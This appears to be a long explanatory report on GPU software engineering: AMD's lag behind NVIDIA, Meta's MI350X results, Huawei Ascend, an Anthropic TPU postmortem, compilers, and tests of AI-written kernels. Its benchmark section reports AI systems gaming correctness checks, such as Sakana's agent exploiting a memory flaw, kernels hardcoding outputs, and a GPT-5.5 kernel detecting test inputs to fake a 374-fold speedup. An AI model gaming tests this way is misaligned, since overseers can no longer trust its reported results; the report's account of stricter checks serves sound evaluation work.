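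AMD is a good place to look for the effects of scarcity because it had money and a strong reason to improve its software. Patel, Chen and Nishball reported in *AMD 2.0* (April 2025) that AMD paid its AI software engineers considerably less than NVIDIA, Google's TPU team, OpenAI's chip team or xAI did, once shares and bonuses were included. They attributed the gap to AMD comparing its salaries with those at Juniper Networks, Cisco and Arm, which don't compete for the same engineers. AMD had over $5 billion in cash, so it could have paid more.

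Pay was one problem, but engineers who had turned AMD down told SemiAnalysis that the job felt like copying features NVIDIA had built two years earlier. People who liked the idea of competing with NVIDIA often preferred Google or OpenAI, which paid more and could use their own chips for their own models.

The article gives no salary figures and relies on private conversations, so the size of the pay gap is uncertain. If the account is right, AMD's trouble is weak evidence of a general shortage, because AMD was offering lower pay than its rivals.

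AMD's engineers also had too few chips. According to the SemiAnalysis comparison, the team responsible for communication between GPUs had reliable access to fewer than 32 MI300X chips at the end of 2024, which is too few to find the faults of a thousand-chip cluster. Patel and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that AMD had less than a twentieth as many GPUs as NVIDIA. With so few chips, hiring more engineers would have helped less than usual.

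### Where AMD stands in 2026

SemiAnalysis has become much more optimistic about AMD. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write that AMD now has a great chance of success if it speeds up production of Helios, its new rack of 72 chips, and gives its own engineers enough GPUs. Those engineers still have too few and have to move between temporary clusters. AMD was adding 8,000 GPUs for them in the second half of 2026, but they would still have less than a tenth as many as NVIDIA's engineers.

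Most of their evidence concerns inference (running finished models) and doesn't fully apply to training. On a single machine, AMD's software is now competitive for some models. Spreading one model over many machines is harder, and techniques that work separately sometimes fail when engineers combine them. In one case, a kernel read memory that nobody had set to a starting value, and the model then wrote fluent text but scored zero on a school mathematics test. AMD fixed the fault in June 2026.

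Very few people seem to do some of this work. AMD plans ambitious work in the second half of 2026 on MoRI, its library for moving data between machines during inference, and Shan and colleagues found that all of it depends on the same five or six engineers. This is the clearest case in which a handful of specialists appear to limit how fast a large company can move. The engineers are also waiting for machines, so their number is not the only limit.

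### What Meta achieved on AMD's chips

Meta began to use AMD's GPUs for inference in 2024, and the MI350X was the first AMD GPU it used to train models for its products. Zhang and colleagues compared the MI350X with the B200 on ten of these models, using the same number of chips and the same batch sizes. The MI350X was 1% faster on average, with results ranging from 18% slower to 30% faster.

The comparison favours AMD in one respect. Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts but the B200 at only 750, so that air can cool it. NVIDIA's standard B200 uses 1,000 watts and would probably have been faster. But equal batch sizes left some of the MI350X's larger memory unused, and three of the models ran better when Meta increased the batch sizes.

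Matrix multiplication, the simplest operation to tune, is still 1.3 to 1.7 times slower on the MI350X, even though the two chips have almost the same rated speed. One reason is that the MI350X lacks hardware for TF32, a format based on 32-bit numbers, and has to emulate it with three 16-bit multiplications. This emulation accounts for most of the 18% deficit in the slowest model. The other reason is that AMD's library is less mature than NVIDIA's, especially for matrices with awkward dimensions. Better attention kernels and faster table lookups offset the slower matrix multiplication.

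One model's move to the MI350X shows roughly how much kernel work contributed to the speedup. Compared with running the model on that chip without special tuning, larger batches, less recomputation and a better arrangement of its tables made it 1.26 times as fast, and kernel work brought the total to 1.5 times. If the two effects multiply, kernel work contributed a factor of about 1.19. The other gains also required someone who understood both the model and the chip, but they were possible because the MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 180 on the B200.

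Zhang and colleagues don't state how many people did the work. The paper has 58 authors, 46 from Meta and 12 from AMD. Some were probably managers or contributed only briefly, and other engineers may be missing from the list. Still, 58 is close to the low end of the earlier estimate that a laboratory has 50 to 150 working specialists in total. AMD published its description of the chip's design in June 2025, so the work took at most about 16 months from then to the paper.

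These results come from recommendation models, most of which train on 64 chips or fewer. Large language models use more regular matrices but need far more chips at once. Recommendation models may be harder to port than language models because they contain so many different kernels, or easier because a small cluster avoids most of the faults that appear at scale. Meta has also tuned language-model training on more than 2,000 MI350X chips, but it has not yet published the speeds.

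### Chinese laboratories and Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips have the least complete record, and company statements differ from press reports. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports training a dense model of 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips at an MFU above 50%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% for a mixture-of-experts model of 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips. Huawei sells these chips, but its claims are detailed enough to suggest that large runs are possible when the chip's designers work alongside the people training the model.

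DeepSeek's experience seems to have been worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its next model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers at its office. DeepSeek reportedly went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than NVIDIA's, with slower links and weaker software, so it is unclear from the report whether hardware or software stopped the run.

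DeepSeek's engineers had already tuned NVIDIA's H800 at the level of individual instructions, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failed run on Ascend. They may have lacked experience with Ascend itself, which is a different kind of scarcity. Outside programmers have used NVIDIA's tools for years, and far fewer people have learned Ascend's faults. A shortage of Ascend chips would also slow a laboratory, but it would not by itself make a run fail on the chips the laboratory already had.

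Another Chinese laboratory, Zhipu, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend. Training an image model of its size is a much easier test of the chips than training a leading language model.

### Anthropic's three chip families

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and has announced that it will add AMD's. This gives it more computing power than any one supplier might provide, but engineers have to optimise the software separately for each kind of chip and check every change on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes what happened when some of those checks failed.

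In August and early September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. One, unrelated to the type of chip, sent requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected Google's chips, called TPUs, and both involved code meant to make Claude faster. In one, a faulty setting sometimes gave high probabilities to words that made no sense, so a few users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Engineers traced the other to XLA, the compiler that turns programs into instructions for TPUs.

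The compiler fault involved the way Claude chooses a word. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of those at random. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many TPUs, which have to sort them together.

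Claude computes the probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but part of the TPU works naturally with 32 bits. To save time, the compiler converts some operations to 32 bits and leaves others alone. Suppose that the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010. In bf16, this rounds to 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and another looks for it among the rounded numbers, no token seems to reach 0.4010, and the best candidate drops out. (The numbers are invented, and Anthropic's code may have failed in a slightly different way.)

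Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they found the mismatch in precision, rewrote the code to avoid it and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

But the workaround had also hidden a second problem. The software used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. It was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, where mistakes hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, though, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Once the workaround was gone, these errors reached users.

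The fault was hard to reproduce. It came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic's usual tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong word. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

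Anthropic withdrew the change from its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to an exact version of top-k, which engineers had avoided because it used to be slow. They found that it was now only slightly slower. Google's compiler team, some of whom had developed the approximate method, worked with Anthropic on a fix.

More engineers might have found the fault sooner, but they could not have avoided every fault in a compiler that another company writes. Specialists help because they can work around such a fault before the supplier fixes it, as the new hire in Hume's account did. Anthropic's difficulties arose in serving a finished model, so they are little evidence of how much an unfamiliar chip would slow training.

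### Was skill the limit?

These cases involve different kinds of problem, and engineers could solve some of them much more easily than others:

| Problem | Cause | What engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch called AMD's slower matrix library | Software | Fix it completely |
| AMD's library chose poor kernels for many matrix sizes | Software | Replace the selection method, reaching 93% of the best speed |
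| Updates to a shared counter were slow on the MI350X | Hardware | Rewrite the kernel to avoid them |
| The MI350X has no TF32 hardware | Hardware | Imitate it, at a cost in speed |
| Links between pairs of MI300X chips were slow | Hardware | Send less data, until AMD redesigned the links |
| AMD's engineers had too few GPUs | Supply | Very little |
| Google's compiler produced wrong results | Vendor's tools | Work around it |

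Worse hardware can't explain most of AMD's deficit in 2024, because software improvements made the same chip much faster within weeks. Physical weaknesses, such as slow links and missing TF32 hardware, explain more of the deficit that remained. There is too little public evidence on Ascend to separate the effects of hardware and software.

Immature tools are a better explanation, but AMD's tools were immature partly because skill was scarce. Specialists build up kernel libraries and compilers over time, and AMD had hired too few of them, so the shortage was now at the laboratory's supplier. Engineers at the supplier also matter more than those at a laboratory, because a fix to the supplier's library helps every customer.

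AMD's engineers were each less productive because they had too few chips, and hiring more people would not have solved that. AMD might have gained more from a thousand extra GPUs than from fifty extra engineers, although public figures are not enough to check this.

A lack of skilled work was probably the main reason AMD's chips trained models so slowly in 2024, but AMD caused much of that lack by its own decisions about pay and equipment. Meta's experience suggests that a rich laboratory can close most of the gap in a year or so, with dozens of people and the manufacturer's help. Smaller companies have to wait for those improvements to reach the public software, as Meta's and AMD's changes to PyTorch and Triton now have.

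The work also has to start again when a manufacturer redesigns its chip. AMD's new MI455X is rated faster than NVIDIA's Rubin at 8-bit arithmetic (20 petaFLOP/s against 17.5), but its instructions differ completely from those of AMD's earlier MI355X. Rubin's instructions closely resemble those of its predecessor, Blackwell. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues found that PyTorch's code for the MI455X had no automated tests on the chip itself and that several of the most important kernels were missing.

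## Do compilers and shared code remove the need for specialists?

Once someone writes and publishes the missing kernels for the MI455X, every AMD customer can install them for free. This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of experts could hold back the whole industry. Suppose a fast attention kernel for a new chip takes two engineers six months. If each of twelve laboratories writes its own, the work takes twelve engineer-years. If the first team to finish publishes its code early enough, the other eleven can work on something else. The number of experts then matters less than whether any of them publishes. OpenAI's guess that five to ten people could now rebuild a GPT-4-level model also depends on reusing code, because those people would start with software from a much larger effort.

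### How much already runs on shared kernels

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) measures how much of several models' running time on A100 chips goes to well-tuned public kernels, such as NVIDIA's matrix multiplications and FlashAttention, and how much goes to kernels that someone could still improve. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to these figures to give the overall speedup if the improvable kernels took no time.

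| Model | Time in well-tuned kernels | Time in improvable kernels | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, inference | 86% | 9% | 1.10 |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, inference | 80% | 17% | 1.20 |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 64% | 16% | 1.19 |
| Recommendation model, training | 33% | 42% | 1.72 |
| Recommendation model, inference | 37% | 58% | 2.39 |

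In language-model training, updating the parameters takes another 18% of the time. This step moves about 88 gigabytes, which takes 59 milliseconds at the bandwidth an A100 can achieve in practice. Agarwal and colleagues measured 56 milliseconds, so a better kernel for the same update would hardly help.

These figures support the copying argument for language models but probably overstate its strength. Agarwal and colleagues sorted kernels by name and assumed that nobody could improve the well-tuned ones. In 2022, the same method would have counted the first FlashAttention kernel as finished, a year before Dao doubled its speed on the same chip. The A100 is six years old, so engineers have had plenty of time to tune software for it. Results from two chips are also a poor guide to the communication losses of a large cluster.

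### The layers of shared code

Engineers can reuse other people's work at several levels, and each leaves them something different to do.

| Layer | Examples | What it supplies or automates | What is left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Finished kernels, and the choice among them | Calling them |
| Template libraries | CUTLASS | Tuned building blocks for matrix kernels | Tile shapes, memory layouts, operations to fuse |
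| Kernel languages | Triton, cuTile, TileLang | Assigning work to threads and managing on-chip memory | The algorithm and its division into tiles |
| Compilers | torch.compile, XLA | Turning a whole model into kernels and fusing neighbouring operations | The model's code, and finding out why it is slow |
| Training frameworks | Megatron-LM, Megatron Core | Dividing a model among chips and moving the data | The mix of parallelism, and keeping the cluster running |

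Vendor libraries are the easiest option to use, but they are also the hardest to change. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of cuBLAS, its matrix library, or of cuDNN, which covers attention and other common operations. An engineer who needs a slightly different operation has to write it with lower-level tools, either templates or a kernel language.

*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) compares several versions of the same matrix multiplication. It took one line of code with cuBLAS, 22 with cuTile (a language that NVIDIA introduced in late 2025), 53 with Triton and 123 with an older, lower-level interface. The 123-line version was by far the slowest of the four on the B200. Low-level code is fast only if its author knows how to use the chip, and a programmer who doesn't will get much faster code from a good compiler.

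The layers also build on one another. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, generates GPU kernels in Triton, and Triton's compiler turns them into machine instructions. According to PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion*, vLLM, a popular program for running trained models, combines compiler-generated kernels with CUTLASS and DeepGEMM. DeepSeek published DeepGEMM, a matrix library, in 2025, so vLLM users benefit from the work of DeepSeek's specialists without having to employ their own.

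### A fusion the compiler makes

PyTorch normally runs a separate kernel for each operation. Suppose a programmer writes softmax as five steps: find the largest number in each row of a table, subtract it, take exponentials, add them up and divide. With one kernel per step, the chip would move the whole table to or from main memory eight times.

Guo, Zadouri and Dao, in *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, show the code that torch.compile produces for softmax, a single kernel that reads the table twice and writes it once. In the first pass, the kernel updates the maximum and the sum together, as FlashAttention does. The generated code does this by calling a routine that engineers had already added to PyTorch, so the method did not originate with the compiler.

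Guo and colleagues' own hand-written kernel reads the table only once. A row of 262,144 numbers takes about a megabyte in 32-bit format, which is too much for the on-chip memory of one multiprocessor. Their kernel therefore spreads each row over several neighbouring multiprocessors, which on the H100 can read each other's shared memory. It ran at 3.01 terabytes a second, counting only the data that softmax has to move, compared with 1.89 for the compiled version. That made it 1.6 times as fast on an operation that looks simple. The gap was largest for rows this long, and the test used PyTorch 2.7.1, so later versions may do better.

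### A change of algorithm it does not find

Plain attention is a softmax between two matrix multiplications, and torch.compile does not derive FlashAttention from code written that way. *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the compiler handles matrix multiplications separately, through templates or vendor libraries. It can attach simple operations on individual numbers to them, but not a softmax or a second multiplication, so the large table of attention scores still goes through main memory.

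PyTorch gets around this by recognising ordinary attention and substituting a hand-written kernel. If a researcher changes the attention formula, the compiler may no longer recognise it. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, helps with some variants. The programmer writes a short function that changes each score, and the tool inserts it into a prepared kernel. Variants that change more than the scores can't be written this way.

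You and colleagues added the missing rules to the compiler. Their version treats matrix multiplication as another kind of sum. It can also run a parallel loop in sequence inside another kernel, which gives up some parallelism but avoids writing intermediate results to memory. The last rule turns a calculation that needs two passes over the data into a single pass with running totals, using the same correction factor as FlashAttention. The correction works because e^(a + b) equals e^a × e^b, and You and colleagues prove that the same rewriting is valid for any operations with the same algebraic structure. The compiler can therefore apply it to formulas that nobody has tuned by hand.

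The extended compiler ran the attention used in AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, at least five times as fast as ordinary torch.compile did. The whole model ran only 6–9% faster, because it spends most of its time on other operations. For more common attention variants, a library of hand-tuned CUDA kernels was still faster in almost every case. The tests covered only inference, and the compiler arrived three years after FlashAttention. Compilers can automate optimisations that experts discover, but someone has to discover them first and then work out the general rule.

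### Measured gaps on recent chips

Yadav and colleagues compared the languages with cuBLAS on three chips. The table gives speeds in teraFLOP/s for multiplying 16-bit matrices with 8,192 rows and columns.

| Chip | cuBLAS | Triton | cuTile | Triton as a share of cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | 509 | 385 | not supported | 76% |
| B200 | 1,672 | 1,033 | 876 | 62% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 385 | 390 | 303 | 101% |

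The gap also depends on matrix size. With 4,096 rows and columns, Triton reached 98% of cuBLAS's speed on the H100. The gap was widest on the B200, the newest data-centre chip in the test, where Triton reached 62–70% depending on the size. If an operation takes 64% of a training step, running it at 62% of its previous speed makes the step 39% longer. A laboratory would not accept that for an ordinary multiplication, because it can call cuBLAS, but it may have little choice when it needs an operation that cuBLAS lacks.

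The attention results vary even more. A 60-line cuTile kernel ran at 1,007 teraFLOP/s on the B200, 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2. But Dao wrote FlashAttention-2 for the older A100, and the FlashAttention-4 paper reports reaching 1,613 teraFLOP/s on the B200. On the RTX PRO 6000, from the same generation as the B200, the cuTile kernel was about half as fast as FlashAttention-2.

Across a wider range of operations, kernels written in kernel languages usually outperform PyTorch's ready-made ones. For *TileBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 operations in both Triton and cuTile and ran them on a B200. On average, Triton was 2.02 times as fast as PyTorch and cuTile was 1.58 times as fast, but Triton was no faster on nine operations and cuTile was no faster on twelve. An automatic search over tile sizes and other settings helped, but most kernels stayed well below the roofline.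 Cui and colleagues suspect that the compiler-generated code and its memory use often matter more than tile size.

In *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, presented at the Hot Chips conference, Dao (2025) roughly estimated what each tool achieves and how long it takes to learn. CuTe-DSL, the most detailed of them, lets a Python programmer control individual threads.

| Tool | Memory-bound kernels | Compute-bound kernels | Time to learn |
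|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile | about 90% of the best speed | 70–80% | hours to days |
| Triton | about 90% | 80–90% | days to weeks |
| CuTe-DSL | 100% | 100% | weeks to months |

Yadav and colleagues' results for Triton on the B200 are below Dao's range for compute-bound kernels, which suggests that his estimates are more accurate for older chips. Still, a programmer who spends a day with torch.compile gets most of the available speed, and getting the rest may take months.

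### Correct but slow

Programmers can still write very slow code in an easy language. Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Correct but Slow*, tested 22 Triton and TileLang kernels on NVIDIA's A100 and GH200. One TileLang kernel computed LayerNorm, a common operation that rescales each token's numbers to a standard range. It passed a standard correctness test but ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch.

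Most of the slow TileLang kernels for this kind of operation had faults that a programmer could repair. Some added numbers one after another, for example. Adding 1,024 numbers that way takes 1,023 steps, whereas threads that add them in pairs need ten rounds. Others converted numbers between formats unnecessarily. An engineer with a little training would find these faults, and Li and colleagues show that two simple measurements are enough to detect them. The kernel's speed relative to the library's and its distance from the roofline together caught every slow kernel in the study.

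Convolutions (the main operation in many image models) and large matrix multiplications remained slower than the library's versions even after optimisation. Li and colleagues attribute this to the code the compilers generate and the limited range of settings that automatic tuning tries. Users of a language can't easily fix such problems, because the compiler itself has to be improved.

*Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that Triton kernels on Meta's own chip reach over 80% of the roofline in matrix multiplication, about the same as kernels that experts tuned in low-level C++. To achieve this, engineers extended the language for the chip and wrote several versions of the kernel for different matrix shapes. Meta needed specialists for this work, but programmers who use the result need to know much less about the chip.

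### New chips and new models come first

Shared code lags behind the model designs and chips it has to support. *KernelBench* points out that FlashAttention, a kernel that speeds up the transformer, appeared five years after the transformer itself. Until then, there was no such kernel to copy. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hand-tuned kernels lost 20–50% of their performance on a new chip design until engineers retuned them.

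The delay may also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Stanford's *KernelBench* page describes a hypothetical researcher whose new form of attention could make a language model 30% more efficient. The first version runs five times slower than normal attention, because normal attention has a tuned kernel and the new form doesn't. A researcher without a kernel specialist might reasonably give up. You et al. also argue that slow implementations have hindered the adoption of several attention variants. It's hard to know how many good ideas researchers have abandoned for this reason, since abandoned experiments rarely become papers.

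### Private code

Chip makers have good reason to publish fast kernels, because better software sells more chips. A laboratory that publishes such software helps its competitors, but some do it anyway. DeepSeek released DeepGEMM, for example, and OpenAI released Triton. But OpenAI has kept many of its kernels private, and outsiders can't tell how much faster those are than the public ones.

ByteDance's 1.34-fold gain over the public Megatron-LM gives some idea of how far private code can outperform public code on whole training runs. Private code doesn't slow down the laboratory that owns it, but competitors have to pay for the same work again, so the total demand for specialists is higher than the copying argument implies.

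### Somebody has to maintain the compilers

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and later led work on Google's TPU software. In *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?*, Lattner (2025) argues that AI lacks what LLVM gave ordinary processors. A company with a new processor could write one LLVM component for it, and existing programs would then run on that processor. For an AI chip, engineers have to support a growing number of combinations of models, number formats, batch sizes and frameworks.

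For example, ten model designs, four number formats and three chips make 120 combinations. A fourth chip would add 40 more. If every combination needed its own tuning, the work would grow faster than any team could. A good common compiler would reduce it to one new component per chip, but so far engineers still tune many of the combinations that customers care about. Lattner runs Modular, which sells an alternative to NVIDIA's software, so he benefits if readers think the existing tools are inadequate, but AMD's experience is consistent with his account.

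Compilers also need new code for each generation of chips. *AI as a Compiler* (2026), an experiment that uses the language model GPT-6 Astra in place of Triton's compiler, lists matrix instructions, copying hardware and on-chip memory that arrived with NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Ordinary users can't benefit from such features until their compiler supports them. The people who add this support need to understand both compilers and the chip, so they are probably at least as hard to find as kernel writers.

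Sharing code makes the few specialists who maintain a compiler or communication library more important, because when they fall behind, all its users have to wait, whereas losing a laboratory's own kernel writer affects only that laboratory. AMD's customers, for example, may have to wait if the five or six engineers behind MoRI take longer than planned.

### Who can rely on shared code

A university group or a start-up that trains a standard language model on NVIDIA chips a year or more old can manage with compilers and shared code. It could gain perhaps 10–20% from better kernels, usually too little to justify a specialist's salary. Most companies that adapt an existing model are in the same position. They still need someone who can measure a program's speed and notice when it is 300 times too slow, but many good programmers can learn that.

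Shared compilers and code work much less well for companies with unusual models. Recommendation systems spend around half their time in kernels with room for improvement, and new forms of attention may have no fast kernel. Makers of new chips can't rely on shared code either, because they have to provide the libraries and compilers that others will use.

Leading laboratories fall in between. They can use public libraries such as cuBLAS and FlashAttention, which cover much of the arithmetic in a language model. But they buy new chips early, change their models often and run clusters so large that no public framework fits them without changes. They also have enough chips to justify paying for small improvements that almost nobody else would pursue. Better compilers will probably let each specialist cover more work, but the laboratories will still need some specialists of their own as long as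 chips and models keep changing.

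## How well do AI systems write fast kernels in independent tests?

A laboratory with a new chip or an unusual model still needs kernels that shared code lacks, and an AI system might be able to write them. Companies report good results from their own systems, such as Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, but outsiders can seldom check those claims. Researchers have also tested commercial models on published tasks. Scores have risen greatly since early 2025, although some of the most impressive early ones were wrong.

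### Write, test, time, repeat

A test usually starts with an operation written in a few lines of PyTorch. The language model writes a kernel that should produce the same result faster. A test program compiles the kernel, runs both versions on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. If they agree within a small tolerance, the program times both versions over many runs. A profiler can then measure how busy the chip's memory and arithmetic units were. The model uses the error messages, timings and profile to write a new version. A model that works through such a loop with its own tools is called an agent.

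Few programming tasks suit automatic feedback as well as kernel writing. The PyTorch code defines the correct output, so a program can check the kernel's results without human judgement. Speed is a single number that takes only seconds to measure, and the roofline shows roughly how much improvement is left.

Han, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts*, measured how much repeated revision and repair help. Their system, CUDAMaster, uses four agents to plan, write code, handle compilation and fix errors. They tested it on 50 tasks, each in 32-bit and 16-bit versions, using an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. With OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, 77% of the kernels were faster than the starting version after a single attempt. With three rounds of revision and up to three repairs per round, 94% were faster, at an average cost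 of 27 cents per task.

The starting versions were untuned kernels, so beating them was easy. Han and colleagues also compared CUDAMaster's kernels with tuned code on six operations. The kernels were up to 1.8 times as fast as cuDNN on a convolution and as cuBLAS on a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers and adds up the results. The speed of a dot product is limited by how fast data can be moved to and from memory, so a fast dot product is little evidence about large matrix multiplications, which take up most of a language model's running time.

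### The first KernelBench scores

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton released *KernelBench* in February 2025, and most later tests build on it. It has 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 whole models. Its main measure is

fast_p = the share of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch's

Suppose a model attempts four tasks. One kernel is wrong, and the others run at 0.5, 1.2 and 3 times PyTorch's speed. Then fast_0 is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. The first scores, from one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S, were low:

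| Model | fast_1, single operations | fast_1, sequences | fast_1, whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |

Many kernels failed to compile or gave wrong answers, perhaps partly because the models had seen little CUDA, which made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code. Feedback also raised the best fast_1 from 12% to 43% on single operations and from 36% to 72% on sequences.

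These scores are now out of date. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 failed on a group of 34 convolution tasks even with 100 attempts at each. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 had solved seven of eight convolutions. Other researchers have extended the tasks to more kinds of hardware. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), for example, covers chips from several makers.

### Sakana's withdrawn claims

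In the same month the benchmark appeared, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that it said sped up common PyTorch operations by 10 to 100 times. Days later, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said the system could exploit other weaknesses in the tasks, and promised to revise its paper and results.

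In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They tested kernels under more varied conditions and used language models to screen out incorrect ones before running them. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), they showed that kernels could pass the original checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, for example by hardcoding outputs for particular inputs. They still reported real gains over PyTorch under the stricter rules.

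The old kernels are still public, in an archive of about 30,000. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used the archive for comparison in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, but first had to reject kernels that gamed the test or merely called PyTorch.

### How a wrong kernel passes

Kernel tests normally allow small differences in output, because rounding varies between kernels. For 16-bit numbers, *KernelBench* allows an absolute error of 0.01. One of its tasks applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The results in each row add up to 1, so a typical result is about 0.0000025, and an output of all zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found this loophole in four of 60 tasks. One of their own generated kernels had scored a 283-fold speedup while writing only 0.3% of its output.

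A roofline estimate would have exposed that kernel. The task has 4,096 rows and requires the chip to read and write about 6.4 gigabytes, which takes an A100 at least three milliseconds. A kernel that finishes much sooner has skipped some of the work. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would also have caught it.

Other shortcuts depend on predictable inputs. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The original test drew its inputs between 0 and 1, where ReLU has no effect. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the shape of the test data and returned the input unchanged, which produced an apparent speedup of 374 times.

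Programs can also appear faster than they are because of timing errors. A GPU works through queues of commands while the main program continues, so a timer that measures only one queue misses work sent to another. Careful testers now stop the timer only after all the work has finished, and they change the inputs between runs. These errors can hide real gains too. Agarwal and colleagues once retracted a valid result because their timing loop left pauses in which the chip lowered its clock speed.

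### The same tasks with fairer rules

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on NVIDIA's H200 in May 2026, with two changes to the original test. It repeated the correctness check with the inputs tripled, divided by 100 and made negative, and it compared the generated kernels with a faster PyTorch baseline. The original test ran PyTorch's matrix multiplications in full 32-bit arithmetic on the ordinary cores, although one line of code would have sent them to the Tensor Cores in the TF32 format. A generated kernel could therefore look several times faster just because it called NVIDIA's library with that setting on.

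GPT-5.5 did best under both sets of rules, but its average speed fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's under the stricter rules. On sequences of operations, most of the drop came from the fairer baseline, which alone cut the score from 1.67 to 0.88. On single operations, the extra correctness checks cut the score from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline cut it further to 0.90. The other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80.

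Kernels with an average speedup below 1 can still be useful, because an engineer can keep PyTorch's version wherever the new one is slower. Given five attempts at each task, GPT-5.5 produced at least one correct kernel that was faster than PyTorch's on 53% of the tasks. However, 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch's, which could rule some of them out for large models.

The test was also harder than ordinary use because the models wrote each kernel in one go, without seeing errors or timings. The 32-bit tasks are also a poor match for current training, which mostly uses 16 or 8 bits. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on sequences of operations. However, PyTorch ran without its compiler, which would have fused some of those operations.

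### What a faster kernel adds to a whole model

Agarwal and colleagues used a tougher baseline, the faster of ordinary and compiled PyTorch, and ran their tests with 16-bit numbers on an A100. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 single operations. After separate checks, 22 of these kernels were faster than PyTorch, by a median factor of 1.235. The open models in the study were all much smaller, and the best of them got 30% right.

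Amdahl's law shows how little that adds to a language model. In the same researchers' profile of a 14-billion-parameter model in training, improvable kernels took 16.1% of the time. If all of them ran 1.235 times as fast, the whole step would speed up by a factor of

1 / (0.839 + 0.161/1.235) = 1.032

GPT-5.6 beat PyTorch on only 39% of the tasks. If it also improved 39% of that time, the step would be 1.2% shorter. The study's own figure is 2.4%, but that depends on the higher success rate and speedup measured on recommendation models. On a cluster that costs $1.75 billion a year, 1.2% would still be worth about $21 million a year.

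The potential speedup is larger for recommendation models. GPT-5.6's kernels ran faster than PyTorch's on five of 12 operations typical of these models, by a median factor of 1.55. The largest speedup, a factor of 6.9, came from combining eight table lookups in one kernel. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that kernels like these would cut the running time of a finished recommendation model by 8.6%.

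Both estimates again treat the well-tuned kernels as finished. Tests on harder operations bear on that assumption.

### Kernels from Alibaba's servers

Benchmark tasks may not resemble the work a company needs. Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) took the tasks in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* from recordings of the company's own servers, which ran trained models on more than 10,000 accelerators. They chose 30 operations in 440 sizes and weighted each operation by its share of the running time. Five operations account for 64% of the weight, and one form of attention alone accounts for 36%.

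The score compares each kernel with the roofline:

score = shortest time the hardware allows / time the kernel takes

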